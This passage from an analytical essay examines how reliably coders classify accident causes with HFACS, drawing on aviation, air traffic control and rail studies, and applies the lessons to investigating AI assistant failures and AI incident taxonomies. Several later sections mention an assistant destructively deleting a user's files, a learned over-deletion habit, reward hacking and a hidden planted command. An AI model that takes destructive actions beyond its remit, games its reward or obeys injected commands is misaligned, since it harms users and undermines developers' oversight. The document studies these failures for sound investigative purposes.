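O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, tested a version of HFACS that the US Department of Defense had extended with 147 detailed codes, known as nanocodes. The codes for skill-based errors, for example, include "checklist error" and "breakdown in visual scan". The coders were 123 Navy and Marine Corps aviators who were training as safety officers and had practised with the scheme for two hours. Each read about one of two real accidents, involving either an aeroplane (58 coders) or a helicopter (65 coders), and marked every code that applied. The exercise was a graded assignment, so they had a reason to take care.

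O’Connor measured agreement on each code with an index called r_wg. It compares the variance of the coders' answers, s², with the variance that random answers would have, σ²:

r_wg = 1 − s² / σ², where σ² = (A² − 1) / 12

A is the number of possible answers. The coders had two, recorded as 1 (the code applies) and 0 (it does not), so σ² is 0.25. For "checklist error", 41 of the 58 coders, or 70.7%, said the code applied. The variance of their answers is 0.707 × 0.293 × 58/57, or about 0.211, and r_wg is 1 − 0.211/0.25 = 0.16.

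The r_wg is only 0.16 even though 71% of the 58 aviators gave the same answer. Two aviators picked at random would agree 58% of the time, while two people tossing coins would match 50% of the time. The aviators' agreement is therefore about 8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 50, which gives 0.16. For yes-or-no answers, r_wg works like kappa with chance agreement fixed at one half. O'Connor took 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement, which requires about 89% of the coders to give the same answer.

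In the aeroplane accident, at least half of the coders chose each of seven codes, with r_wg values from 0 to 0.29. In the helicopter accident, the highest r_wg for a code that most coders chose was 0.56, for "command oversight inadequate", which 87.7% of them chose. No code that a majority chose reached the threshold in either accident. The coders agreed much more about which codes to reject. Among the codes that most of them rejected, r_wg passed 0.6 for 72% in the aeroplane accident and 88% in the helicopter accident.

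Coders reject far more codes than they select, so average agreement mostly reflects the rejected codes. For the aeroplane accident, the mean r_wg is about 0.72 over all 147 codes, but about 0.10 over the seven codes that at least half of the coders chose. Much of the agreement over all the codes took little skill to achieve because, as O’Connor points out, a coder can dismiss 35 codes at once if the weather, the technology and the crew's health clearly had nothing to do with an accident.

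A simpler example shows how much the choice of statistic matters. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of the 147 codes and have 5 in common. They agree on 93% of the codes, because both marked 5 and neither marked 132. Their score is 0.86 if chance agreement is fixed at one half, as in r_wg. Cohen's kappa, which allows for how rarely each coder marks a code, is 0.46. Both coders marked a third of the 15 codes that at least one of them marked. A study that gave coders a long checklist of possible causes for assistant failures could report any of these figures, but only the last describes how far the coders agree about what went wrong.

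O'Connor thought that overlapping codes caused much of the disagreement. The scheme defines complacency partly as "an attitude of overconfidence", and overconfidence is a separate code. He recommended removing or merging at least a third of the codes and giving users more training. He also noted that in a real naval investigation a board discusses the evidence, and that nobody knew how discussion would affect the coding.

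### Coders who label causes already found

Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked coders only to classify causes, not to identify them. The 125 coders were safety professionals from several industries who had just finished a two-day HFACS course. They all classified the same 95 short statements of a cause, drawn from real accident reports, with five statements for each of the 19 HFACS categories. Ergai (2013) first reported the work in a dissertation with the same title, which gives the detailed results.

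The main statistic was Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the share of paired labels that differ, and D_e is the share that would differ by chance. When the researchers counted only which of the four levels a label belonged to, pairs of coders disagreed 15.2% of the time. They would disagree about 73% of the time by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.152/0.73, or 0.79. For the 19 categories, pairs agreed on 68.7% of the statements and alpha was 0.67. By the usual convention, an alpha of about 0.8 or more is reliable and one between 0.667 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions, so the category labels just reach the tentative range.

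| HFACS level | Alpha for the level | Strongest category | Weakest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 0.82 | Routine violation, 0.76 | Decision error, 0.46 |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | 0.80 | Physical environment, 0.82 | Adverse physiological state, 0.63 |
| Unsafe supervision | 0.73 | Failure to correct a known problem, 0.82 | Planned inappropriate operations, 0.49 |
| Organisational influences | 0.80 | Organisational climate, 0.80 | Resource management, 0.62 |

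Decision errors had the lowest alpha, and skill-based errors, at 0.56, were also among the five categories with the lowest alpha. Decision errors correspond roughly to mistakes, and skill-based errors to slips. Coders usually recognised that a statement described an unsafe act, but they often disagreed about which of these two types it was. For one statement, 66% chose decision error and 31% chose skill-based error. Anyone deciding whether an assistant deleted the wrong folder through a slip or a bad plan has to make the same distinction, usually with less training than these coders had.

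Some of this disagreement arises because individual coders are inconsistent. Two weeks later, 59 of the 125 coded the statements again. Alpha between a coder's first and second attempts averaged 0.77 for the 19 categories, but only 0.57 for decision errors.

Coders also differed in how far back they looked for a cause. One statement said a technical worker lacked the skills needed for the job. Half of the coders took this literally and labelled it a limitation of the worker. Another 31% chose inadequate supervision or resource management, and Ergai suggests they were thinking about who had hired the worker. Coders of assistant failures could easily split in the same way, with some choosing a learned disposition as the cause and others the reward that produced it.

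The statements were probably easier to code than most real findings. Ergai tested them twice on ten graduate students and reworded those that many students got wrong or found ambiguous. Agreement of 0.67 is therefore closer to what coders can reach with HFACS under good conditions than to what they reach in ordinary use.

### Why finding a cause is harder than labelling one

One of the statements came from the US investigation into the loss of the fishing vessel Katmai. The investigators reported winds of 60 to 70 knots and waves of 20 to 30 feet, and wrote that the captain continued to fish despite severe forecasts and the ship's exposed position. They added that the crew had finished fishing and begun storing their gear for the return to port. The coders saw only a sentence saying that the captain "chose to continue fishing" despite the forecasts and the location.

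That sentence gives a coder one event to label, and the word "chose" already hints at a decision error. A coder who starts from the narrative has to decide whether the storm counts as a cause, whether the choice to go on fishing does, and whether to ask what led to that choice. Two coders may also divide the same events differently, so that one records a single cause and the other three. If a coder overlooks something in the narrative, nothing prompts them to consider it, whereas a prepared list shows every item to every coder.

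Coders can differ in which causes they notice and in how they label them, and the two kinds of disagreement compound. Suppose two coders each notice any given cause 70% of the time, independently of each other, and choose the same label 80% of the time when both notice it. Both notice 49% of the causes, and at least one notices 91%. They record the same label for 0.49 × 0.8 = 39% of all the causes, which is 43% of those that either coder records. Coders who agree on 80% of labels in a test like Ergai's could therefore agree on fewer than half of the causes in a real investigation.

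Coders can disagree even when the causes have been picked out in advance. In a study of military air traffic control, *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011), air traffic controllers and human factors specialists coded findings that Olsen had already identified in 14 incident reports. They used the ordinary categories, without nanocodes. According to Ergai, the four controllers reached 36.1% agreement on the categories and 64.8% on the four levels, while the three specialists reached 34.5% and 56.4%. The comparable raw figures for Ergai's coders were 68.7% for categories and 84.8% for levels.

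Ergai attributes the gap mainly to training, because Olsen's coders taught themselves from a workbook and Ergai's had attended a two-day class. The wording of the findings may matter too, since Ergai tested the 95 statements for clarity and nobody had tested Olsen's findings that way. With seven coders the exact percentages are uncertain, but the specialists did no better than the controllers, so professional knowledge of human error doesn't seem to have made up for whatever the training or wording lacked.

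Wang, Wang and colleagues (2011) published an article in the *Journal of Quality and Reliability Engineering* with the same title as Olsen's study in *Safety Science* and an almost identical abstract, including the two groups of coders and the 14 reports. The journal retracted it in January 2021, probably because of the overlap. Olsen's article is the one to rely on, and the retracted one should not be counted as a second trial with the same result, because the two overlap so closely.

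Reviewers can agree well on causes when the question is narrow. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* describes reviewers who read the records of 430 surgical deaths and judged whether a non-technical error, such as poor communication or a bad decision, had contributed. Their kappa on that question was 0.89. The tool has only four categories of error, and its developers had refined it after a first pilot, but kappa for overall agreement across the categories was lower, at 0.69. People who investigate assistant failures might therefore agree more often if they answered a few specific questions, such as whether hostile text reached the model, than if they listed every cause they could find.

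### The dispute over whether HFACS is reliable

The mixed results led to a public argument. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reviewed 14 papers in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* and concluded that most reported acceptable agreement. Wiegmann and Shappell developed HFACS. In a letter to the journal, Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that the review had misrepresented three studies of the defence version, including O'Connor's. The review listed them as "reliable" because their overall averages were high, although the researchers had explained that this was because coders rejected codes that clearly did not apply.

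Burnham also counted the evidence differently, finding that eight of the 14 papers had not specifically examined reliability. Of the six that had, five found the scheme unreliable, and the sixth used only two raters. Burnham added that in October 2015 the Air Force had stopped using the scheme for its less serious ground accidents because the coding was unreliable.

Shappell answered Burnham in the same issue. He argued that each organisation writes its own nanocodes, so they are not part of HFACS and disagreement over them should not count against its 19 categories. He blamed some of the poor results on studies that gave coders too little training, used too few accidents, or made coders find the causes before classifying them. He thought it unwise to discard the whole framework when the Air Force could have cut the number of nanocodes.

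Burnham is right about the averages, as the figures for the aeroplane accident show. Shappell is right that poor agreement on 147 codes does not prove poor agreement on 19 categories, and Burnham's count leaves out the 2016 study of 125 coders, which supports Shappell. But in Olsen's trial, coders also agreed poorly on the 19 categories when they didn't use nanocodes. In an earlier Australian study that Ergai summarises, eleven air traffic controllers using a defence version of HFACS agreed on 19.8% of the detailed codes and 39.9% of the categories. Four coders who recoded their reports 4 to 20 months later matched their own earlier categories less than half of the time.

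Shappell's methodological objection to asking coders to find the causes is harder to accept for assistant failures. He argues that analysts typically use HFACS after an investigation, to sort causes that the investigators have already listed. That is fair for a large accident database. In the biggest exercise of this kind that Ergai describes, five raters classified more than 6,000 causal factors from 2,500 general aviation accidents, with an average kappa of 0.72. But many accounts of assistant failures are forum posts or news stories with no official list of causes. Whoever codes them has to find the causes as well as classify them, so O'Connor's aviators are the closer comparison.

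### Coders who agree on the wrong answer

O'Connor also tested the aviators' accuracy by comparing their choices with a reference list by two psychologists experienced in accident investigation. The list had 21 codes for the aeroplane accident and 26 for the helicopter accident. The aviators matched the psychologists more often than chance on six of the aeroplane codes (29%) and nine of the helicopter codes (35%). They disagreed with them more often than chance on eight of the aeroplane codes and nine of the helicopter codes. Results for the remaining codes were no different from chance.

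The 29% may be too high. It includes two codes, "task misprioritization" and "program and policy risk assessment", for which O'Connor reports that 74.1% and 89.6% of the aviators agreed with the psychologists, but neither appears in the paper's list of codes that at least half of the aviators chose. If most aviators rejected both, the true figure is four out of 21, or 19%.

Coders can agree with each other and still be wrong. The psychologists judged that "directed violation", a type of violation by a supervisor, applied to the aeroplane accident, but only six of the 58 aviators marked it. By the formula above, r_wg for this code is 0.62, which passes the threshold for substantial agreement. So if the psychologists were right, the aviators agreed substantially on a wrong answer. But the psychologists may have been wrong. They settled their list by consensus, O'Connor puts "experts" in quotation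 marks, and nobody could repeat the flight without the supposed violation to see whether the accident still happened.

Ergai's dissertation contains a similar case, in which most coders chose a category that Ergai had not intended. Ergai wrote five statements for each category, but perceptual error was the most popular choice for six statements and technological environment for only four. At least one of the six must therefore have been written for another category, and at least 58% of the coders chose perceptual error for each of them. More coders with the same training would probably have produced the same majority.

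Coders can also agree closely on an easier question than the one readers care about. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, two researchers independently classified 40 hospital investigations by type of incident and reached a kappa of 0.95, and they reached 0.82 on the more detailed question of what had gone wrong in the process of care. But for the contributing factors, which come closest to causes, a single researcher coded each report and the team discussed unclear cases every week. Discussion may well improve the labels, but it doesn't measure how often two people would have chosen the same ones independently.

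*Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* reports no figure for agreement about causes, on the grounds that its categories were not mutually exclusive. The four causes of assistant failure can also overlap. O'Connor's method can still measure agreement in such cases, because it treats each code as a separate yes-or-no question and so allows a case to have several causes.

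Another approach ties each category to something a coder can point to in the text. *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity*, which draws on Korean investigation reports, lists typical findings for each category. Coders marked a category as present only when the investigators had explicitly named such a finding as a cause or contributing element. This rule should make coders more consistent, because they rely on the investigators to identify causes. But coders also repeat any mistakes the investigators made, and the data omit any cause the investigators missed.

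Researchers have begun to use language models for the coding. The survey *A New Era in Human Factors Engineering (2024)* describes SafeAeroBERT, which Andrade and Walsh trained on aviation safety reports to sort them into four classes by cause. It did especially well on weather and procedures. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis (2025)* used reinforcement learning to train a language model to apply HFACS to US accident reports. Today's models are much more capable than those in the 2024 survey, and a model doesn't tire during long coding jobs as people do. Ergai suspected that inattention had lowered agreement among the human coders, and had shortened the test because students in the pilot tired after about 100 statements.

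However, researchers still need a reliable standard to check a more capable model against. If they score a model by its match with human labels, it can get a perfect score for repeating a mistake the coders shared, such as the one over "directed violation". When trained people split two to one on a statement, as with the decision error above, it isn't clear which label the model should learn.

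## What error classification has contributed to accident investigation

Even perfect agreement on how to label accidents would not make them less likely. To find out whether the labels help, researchers would have to code many reports, make changes based on the results, and measure what happened next. In air traffic control, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) coded a good deal of reports and made a good deal of changes based on the results, but it did very little to measure the effects.

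### Coding 5,011 air traffic control errors

The FAA records an operational error when the air traffic system lets an aircraft come closer to another aircraft, to terrain or to an obstacle than the rules allow. An investigator then fills in a form with a checklist of possible causes, such as "incorrect input" or "overlapping data blocks". For *Examining ATC Operational Errors Using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Scarborough, Bailey and Pounds, 2005), two air traffic specialists assigned 48 checklist items to HFACS categories. The researchers then applied those assignments to 10,754 causes that investigators had ticked in 5,011 reports from 1998 to 2002. After they dropped 1,350 causes marked "other", 86% of the remaining 9,404 were skill-based errors and 14% were decision errors.

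Scarborough and colleagues concluded from this that the FAA should put more effort into having controllers practise basic skills, such as scanning a radar display, because software that helps them choose routes can only prevent errors that come from poor decisions.

The 86% is less reliable than it looks. Nobody coded the 5,011 incidents individually, so every tick beside a given item received the same label, whatever had happened. Two items, failing to comprehend displayed data and failing to project its future status, account for 3,601 of the causes. The specialists called both skill-based errors, but a controller who misjudges where the traffic is heading could just as well have made a decision error. If the specialists had classified both items as decision errors, the share of skill-based errors would have been 48%.

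The specialists assigned no causes to the levels of HFACS above unsafe acts, because the form had no place to record causes in working conditions, supervision or the organisation. The percentages therefore can't show whether supervision played a part. *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006) cites a study that found a statistically significant link between a decline in supervisory staffing and the rise in operational errors.

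This gap is probably the most useful thing the coding revealed. Earlier attempts to analyse the forms had run into it too, and the FAA and its European counterpart, Eurocontrol, developed an interview method called JANUS to fill it. JANUS leads an investigator through questions about what the controller perceived, remembered and decided, and about the surrounding conditions. Pounds and Ferrante (2003), in *FAA Strategies for Reducing Operational Error Causal Factors*, reported promising trials, but said that only a long-term study could show whether the method helped reduce errors.

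### What the FAA changed and whether errors fell

The FAA had been acting on the causes it recorded for years. One campaign dealt with readback errors, in which a pilot repeats an instruction wrongly and the controller doesn't notice. For example, the controller clears an aircraft to 10,000 feet and the pilot answers "12,000". The FAA sent every facility a mandatory video briefing on the subject, made each January an awareness month, and had staff listen to random recordings.

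Another campaign dealt with handovers. About 35% of 1,056 operational errors between 1997 and 2000 happened within 20 minutes of a controller taking over a position. The FAA told managers to validate their handover checklists and supervisors to make sure controllers used them.

However, the timing does not clearly implicate handovers. By Pounds and Ferrante's figures, about 9% of the errors happened in the first five minutes, another 9% in the next five, and 17% in the ten after that. The rate was steady, whereas poor handovers would be expected to cause most of their errors at the start. If controllers typically worked for an hour at a time, a third of all errors would fall in the first 20 minutes by chance. On the forms that Scarborough and colleagues coded, investigators attributed only 143 of the 9,404 causes to handover briefings. Better checklists may still have been worth having, but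 these data give little reason to expect them to reduce errors much.

It is hard to say whether any of this worked. The error rate rose from 0.60 per 100,000 operations in 1999 to 0.74 in 2001, then fell to 0.66 in 2002, but several campaigns were running and air traffic declined after September 2001. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Actions to Reduce Operational Errors and Deviations Have Not Been Effective* (2000) had reported a 51% increase in errors, from 764 to 1,154. Pounds and Ferrante also described a new programme to train controllers' attention, but acknowledged that nobody could yet objectively measure whether the skills would carry over to real traffic.

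Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 154 documents published between 1960 and 2005, and 222 initiatives to reduce errors between 1986 and 2005. Some reports described initiatives as successful, but the reviewers found little documentation to support this, and nobody had followed up systematically enough to learn which ones worked. They also found that analysts had repeatedly run similar analyses on the same data and reached the same findings. Classification may still have prevented errors, but the FAA spent two decades acting on classified causes without collecting the evidence that would show whether it did.

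Researchers have also used coded causes to rank problems by cost. *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity* covers 105 accidents from Korean reports published between 2011 and 2025. Accidents in which investigators had identified poor management oversight, poor maintenance or unreliable equipment tended to cost more. The cost figures cover property damage and disruption but not deaths or injuries. The result could help a railway decide which problems to look at first, but it doesn't show that better maintenance would make accidents less costly, because faulty track may just be more likely to cause derailments, which wreck trains and track.

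### Whether a category explains anything

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and critic of error classification, argues that a category can relabel an error without explaining it. For example, in 1997 the FAA added three items to the checklist on its forms: failing to detect displayed data, failing to comprehend it, and failing to project its future status. Investigators then used the "other" box in that part of the form less often and ticked the new items instead. From 1998 to 2002, these three items made up 5,048 of the 9,404 coded causes, or 54%.

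Suppose two aircraft converge on a radar screen and the controller does nothing. Calling this a "failure to detect displayed data" adds little to that description, and translating it into "skill-based error" just adds another label. An investigator can't tell from either label whether the controller was tired, the data blocks overlapped, or a colleague was asking a question at the time.

Dekker also objects to counting errors as a measure of safety, writing in *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* that such counts uphold "an illusion of rationality and control" and may offer no real insight. A controller who makes many small slips and catches them all may be safer than one who makes few and misses them, but a count would rank the second controller as safer. In *Disinheriting Fitts and Jones '47*, Dekker argues that classifying errors and punishing individuals both betray the founding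 studies of human factors in aviation. He wants investigators to study how people create safety while juggling competing goals, and how that breaks down.

Defenders of classification answer that a category is where an investigation starts, since HFACS coders are supposed to go on to look for the causes behind each unsafe act. Chan and Li describe a companion tool, the Human Factors Intervention Matrix, which matches each category with possible changes to the organisation, crew, technology, task or environment. Safety managers then rate each proposal on cost, acceptability, feasibility, likely effectiveness and sustainability. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* makes the more modest case that different taxonomies serve different purposes, depending on whether the user cares most about the intention, action, outcome or context.

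This is a fair defence of HFACS as its developers designed it, but not of the FAA exercise, where the forms gave the coders no information above the level of the unsafe act. Dekker's objection is also limited, because a label that explains little can still be useful if it predicts which remedy will work. "Skill-based error" would be a useful label if practice in scanning reduced those errors more than training in decision-making did. The FAA could have tested this by giving different training to different facilities. The same test applies to AI assistants. Calling a deletion "misalignment" explains nothing if the deletion is the only evidence of the disposition, but the label would be useful if it correctly predicted that retraining would stop the deletions and a clearer instruction would not.

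### Error as a judgement made afterwards

Erik Hollnagel and René Amalberti make the more basic objection that "human error" is a judgement people make after the event. In a table of definitions in *Reducing maritime accidents in ships by tackling human error* (Dominguez-Péry, Vuddaraju and colleagues, 2021), Hollnagel calls it "the post hoc attribution of a cause to an observed outcome". In the same table, Rasmussen says that when a disturbance makes a system perform worse than usual, people will probably blame human error if a reasonable human act could have counteracted the disturbance.

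On this view, investigators label an action an error because of its outcome, rather than finding the error in the record as they would find a cracked bolt. An air traffic controller may delay a call to one aircraft by ten seconds to deal with another. On most days this is a sensible way to manage a heavy workload, but if the first aircraft strays too close to a third, investigators call the same delay an error.

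The best reply to this objection is that Norman and Reason judge a slip against the person's own intention, so it is still a slip even if it causes no harm. The objection therefore doesn't apply to slips, at least when someone has recorded the intention. It is a bigger problem for mistakes, because often the main evidence that a plan was bad is that it failed.

Massaiu, in a review of theories of human performance, accepts that error is a normative concept. To call something an error, an analyst must compare it with a standard of correct performance, and the choice of standard depends on the analyst's theory. Massaiu suggests more accountable ways of using these standards, which seems better than no longer classifying anything as an error. Someone investigating an AI assistant could write down what a competent assistant should have done with the same request and information, ideally before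 learning how much damage the actual one caused.

### Accidents without a failed part

Reason's best-known idea, the Swiss cheese model, pictures an organisation's defences as slices of cheese whose holes are active and latent failures. An accident happens when the holes line up. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects this picture and thinks accidents arise from inadequate control of a whole system. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), regulators, managers, operators and software each have to keep the process below them within safe limits, and need accurate feedback to do so. Investigators who use STAMP ask which limits were not enforced, and why.

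The strongest reason for this view is that an accident can happen when every part has worked as designed. Suppose an assistant deletes duplicate drafts, as the user asked. A synchronisation program copies the deletion to the user's backup, and a storage tool empties the bin that night to save space. The next day the user finds that one of the "duplicates" contained changes they needed. An investigator looking for the error may blame the assistant because it acted first, but the underlying problem is that nobody had made sure a deletion could be undone.

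Leveson also argues that Reason merely reinvented the domino model of H. W. Heinrich, who in 1931 compared an accident to a row of falling dominoes. Hopkins (2023) answers this in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*. Hopkins wrote for a volume in Reason's honour and is openly on Reason's side, but the central argument is good. The fall of the first domino is a sufficient cause, because it makes the last one fall. The accident would not have happened without the hole in a slice of cheese, but that hole is only a necessary cause, because the next slice will normally stop the sequence. Hopkins adds that Reason's fuller diagram traces errors back to the organisation and allows for accidents with no front-line error. Neither space shuttle disaster, for example, involved an unsafe act by the crew.

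Hopkins uses the same distinction against Dekker, who had argued that looking back at accidents is of limited use because the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins replies that preventing accidents doesn't require predicting them. It is enough to find a condition that someone can change and without which the accident would not have happened.

Hopkins argues persuasively that the Swiss cheese model is not a row of dominoes. Reason, Hollnagel and Jean Paries had already contested similar criticisms in 2006, as *Safety analysis in a modern railway setting* (Barnatt and Jack, 2018) points out. But Hopkins's defence is weaker on interactions between the parts of a system. If three barriers each fail once in 100 times, independently of each other, all three will fail together once in a million times. If one cost-cutting decision disables all three in one of every 1,000 cases, the chance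 is about 1,000 times higher. Hopkins accepts that barriers often depend on each other and rightly says that this is not the model's fault, but the model doesn't prompt an investigator to look for such links. In the case of the lost draft, nobody had planned a barrier between the assistant and the backup, so an investigator using the model would have had no slice to check for holes.

### Several methods applied to one accident

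One way to test these arguments is to analyse the same accident by different methods. In February 2007, a passenger train derailed at a set of points near Grayrigg, in the north of England. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's official report, *Derailment at Grayrigg, 23 February 2007* (2008), covers the degraded points, inspection and maintenance, management at the track owner Network Rail, and safety regulation.

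Underwood and Waterson (2014), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed the derailment using the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation model, AcciMap and STAMP. The Bureau's model is based on the Swiss Cheese Model and works back from individual actions to local conditions, risk controls and the organisation. AcciMap is a diagram that links causes across levels, from the equipment up to government.

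Underwood and Waterson found that all three methods could provide a systems approach, including the one based on Swiss cheese. This counts against the claim that the Swiss cheese model confines investigators to a simple chain of events. STAMP expressed the ideas of systems theory more clearly, while the other two methods gave more compact diagrams. Underwood and Waterson suggested that the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness may make STAMP better suited to research. But the comparison covered only one accident, and the official investigators had already looked into management and regulation, so an analysis using any of the three methods could draw on their findings. The comparison can't show whether a team that used STAMP from the first day would have collected different evidence.

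*Why-Because Analysis of the Glenbrook, NSW Rail Accident* (Ladkin, 2005) compares an AcciMap drawn by Hopkins with a Why-Because Analysis of the same accident, a collision near Sydney in December 1999 in which a passenger train ran into the back of another that was just moving off from a signal. An AcciMap is mainly useful for showing who could have acted, and at what level. Why-Because Analysis is stricter about whether each link is real, because the analyst has to ask whether the effect would still have happened without the cause. An investigation of an AI assistant needs both, since a diagram could show a training reward as a cause of a deletion without anyone having checked that the reward made a difference.

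### Hindsight and who gets the blame

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, and this biases how they judge the decisions that preceded it. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how foreseeable it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. A controller's delay or a user's decision to give an assistant full access to a computer can look reckless after an accident, even if thousands of people do the same every day without harm.

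Hopkins argues that hindsight distorts judgement mainly when the aim is to allocate blame, and that it is an advantage when the aim is to prevent the next accident, because it reveals things the people involved could not see. This is only partly right, because hindsight can also mislead people who have no interest in blame. For example, investigators attributed a sizeable share of operational errors to readback errors, but Schroeder and colleagues report that few readback errors in recordings of controllers and pilots led to an operational error. Someone who studies only the failures will notice how often readback errors appear in them, but not how often they pass without consequence.

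Schroeder and colleagues therefore recommended collecting data on normal operations as well. Investigators of AI assistant failures need the same kind of baseline. If an assistant failed to list a folder's contents before 80% of its harmful deletions, that matters only if it skipped the step less often before harmless deletions.

The FAA also had a system called SATORI that partly addressed hindsight by replaying radar data in sync with voice recordings. It lets an investigator see roughly what the controller saw, and staff have also used it to review randomly chosen periods in which nothing went wrong. But an investigator replaying an incident still knows in advance which two aircraft to watch.

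People who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet about errors, so many safety bodies separate learning from fault-finding. Korean law, for example, directs the country's accident investigators to improve safety, not to attribute fault. Under an FAA order, identifying operational errors "without fear of reprisal" is "an absolute requirement". Dekker thinks that the categories themselves can undermine this separation, since words such as "violation" and "complacency" carry a moral judgement. Hopkins replies that Reason's model is for finding the conditions that provoke errors, not for blaming the people who make them. That is a fair account of Reason's intention, but a manager who reads "violation" in a database may not know of it and may take the word as blame.

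The policy was also hard to carry out. In the FAA's en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, software nicknamed the "snitch patch" detected losses of separation automatically. Towers and approach control facilities depended on people to report themselves or each other, and the Inspector General worried that people reported too few errors. In 2007, auditors investigated the approach control facility at Dallas–Fort Worth after whistleblowers alleged that managers were intentionally misclassifying operational errors. According to *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009), two congressional chairmen then asked for a wider review because they feared other facilities had the same reporting problems.

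When incentives affect reporting, even the total number of errors is hard to interpret. Recorded operational errors rose by 53% between 2009 and 2010. Spence (2011) reported in *What's behind jump in controller errors?* that experts at a Senate hearing could not say whether controllers had made more errors or had become better at reporting them. If an AI company made it easier for users to report failures, its failure count could also rise without any change in the model.

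A coder's own position can also affect which label they choose. Chan and Li asked airline pilots to classify the causes of accidents with HFACS and analysed 144 valid responses. Pilots with at least 10,000 flying hours were more inclined than less experienced pilots to attribute failures to the higher levels of the scheme. Chan and Li think this is partly because senior people find it easier to fault those at the top.

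AI developers usually investigate their own assistants, so their staff have a stake in how a failure is classified. Attributing a failure to a user who granted too much access, rather than to misalignment, places the fault outside the company. A label that suits someone can still be correct, but outsiders can check it only if the developer publishes the evidence behind it.

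## How AI taxonomies and incident databases record causes

Some schemes classify AI failures by whether anyone intended harm, others by how the system led to the harm, and others by what the behaviour looked like. The four versions of the Invoices deletion (a server fault, a habit of deleting too much, an over-broad standing instruction and a hidden command) are a convenient test of these schemes, because a scheme that puts two of them in the same category doesn't distinguish their causes.

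### What the main schemes sort by

Microsoft's 2019 scheme sorts failures by whether an adversary caused them. Siva Kumar and colleagues list eleven intentional failures, such as poisoning a model's training data, and six unintended ones. One of the six is reward hacking, which they define by a mismatch between the stated reward and the true one, so the scheme covers a specification gap in training. Another is side effects, where a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal, which would cover the habit of deleting too much. The scheme doesn't cover the server fault, because its definition requires a "formally correct" outcome and a corrupted calculation isn't one. In 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a successor for agents. It separates failures that are new with agents from older ones, and security failures from safety failures, which roughly keeps the 2019 division between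 attacks and accidents.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of very capable AI divides risks into four areas. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, and in a mistake it does harm without realising it. Structural risks come from many people and systems interacting, with no single one at fault. Whether a failure is misalignment or a mistake depends on what the system knew, so this classification also has the problem of establishing intention. The habit of deleting too much would be a mistake if the model didn't recognise that the user would object, and misalignment if it did.

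*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes six mechanisms derived from more than 200 real incidents and then checked on a random sample of 200. The intentional ones are harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is deployed.

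The category "AI failure" covers errors, malfunctions and bias, so it includes both the server fault and the habit of deleting too much. A specification gap is closer to integration harm. In one of Hoffmann's examples, Amazon's algorithms for promoting popular and relevant products also promoted books with vaccine misinformation. The algorithms optimized for the goal their designers had set, but that goal was incomplete.

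The causal taxonomy in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Risk Repository has three axes: whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that MIT also applies these axes to incidents in its AI Incident Tracker. The axes record more about who was responsible than about how the failure happened.

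The table files the four versions of the deletion as closely as each scheme's definitions allow.

| Scheme | Server fault | Habit of deleting too much | Over-broad instruction | Hidden command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2019 | No category | Side effects | Closest to reward hacking | Intentional failure |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Mistake | Mistake or misalignment | Mistake | Closest to misuse |
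| CSET, 2025 | AI failure | AI failure | Integration harm | Attack on an AI system |
| MIT causal axes | AI, unintentional | AI, unintentional | Human, unintentional | Human, intentional |

All four schemes separate the hidden command from other causes, but they do much less to separate a glitch from a learned disposition. CSET and MIT put those two in the same category. Google DeepMind separates them only when the model knew what it was doing, and Microsoft does so only by leaving the glitch out. This is understandable, because the schemes were mostly meant for planning safeguards or counting harms, and an attacker obviously requires a different safeguard.

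In 2025, Watson and Hessami described AI failures by analogy with psychiatric disorders. They named more than 30 syndromes, including one for systems that confidently make things up. The analogy suits learned dispositions because a psychiatric diagnosis usually requires a persistent pattern rather than one odd act. But psychiatrists define most disorders by their symptoms, often without knowing the cause. A name like "deletion syndrome" wouldn't show whether an assistant acquired the problem from a bad reward or from poisoned data.

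### A chain from training to action

Ezell and colleagues come closest to a scheme for finding the cause of a single failure. In their causal chain, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors. System factors include scaffolding, the code that feeds the model its inputs and passes its outputs to tools. Cognitive errors can occur at four stages that an agent repeats as it works.

Their example is a coding assistant that has to add payments to a web application. It may overlook existing code that already does part of the job (an error of observation) or fail to see that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly (understanding). It may build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or forget to handle errors in the code it writes (action execution). Each error suggests a different place to look for an earlier cause. For instance,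 an assistant that overlooked a file may have used a tool that cut off long listings, while one that chose the riskier form may have been rewarded for quick results in training.

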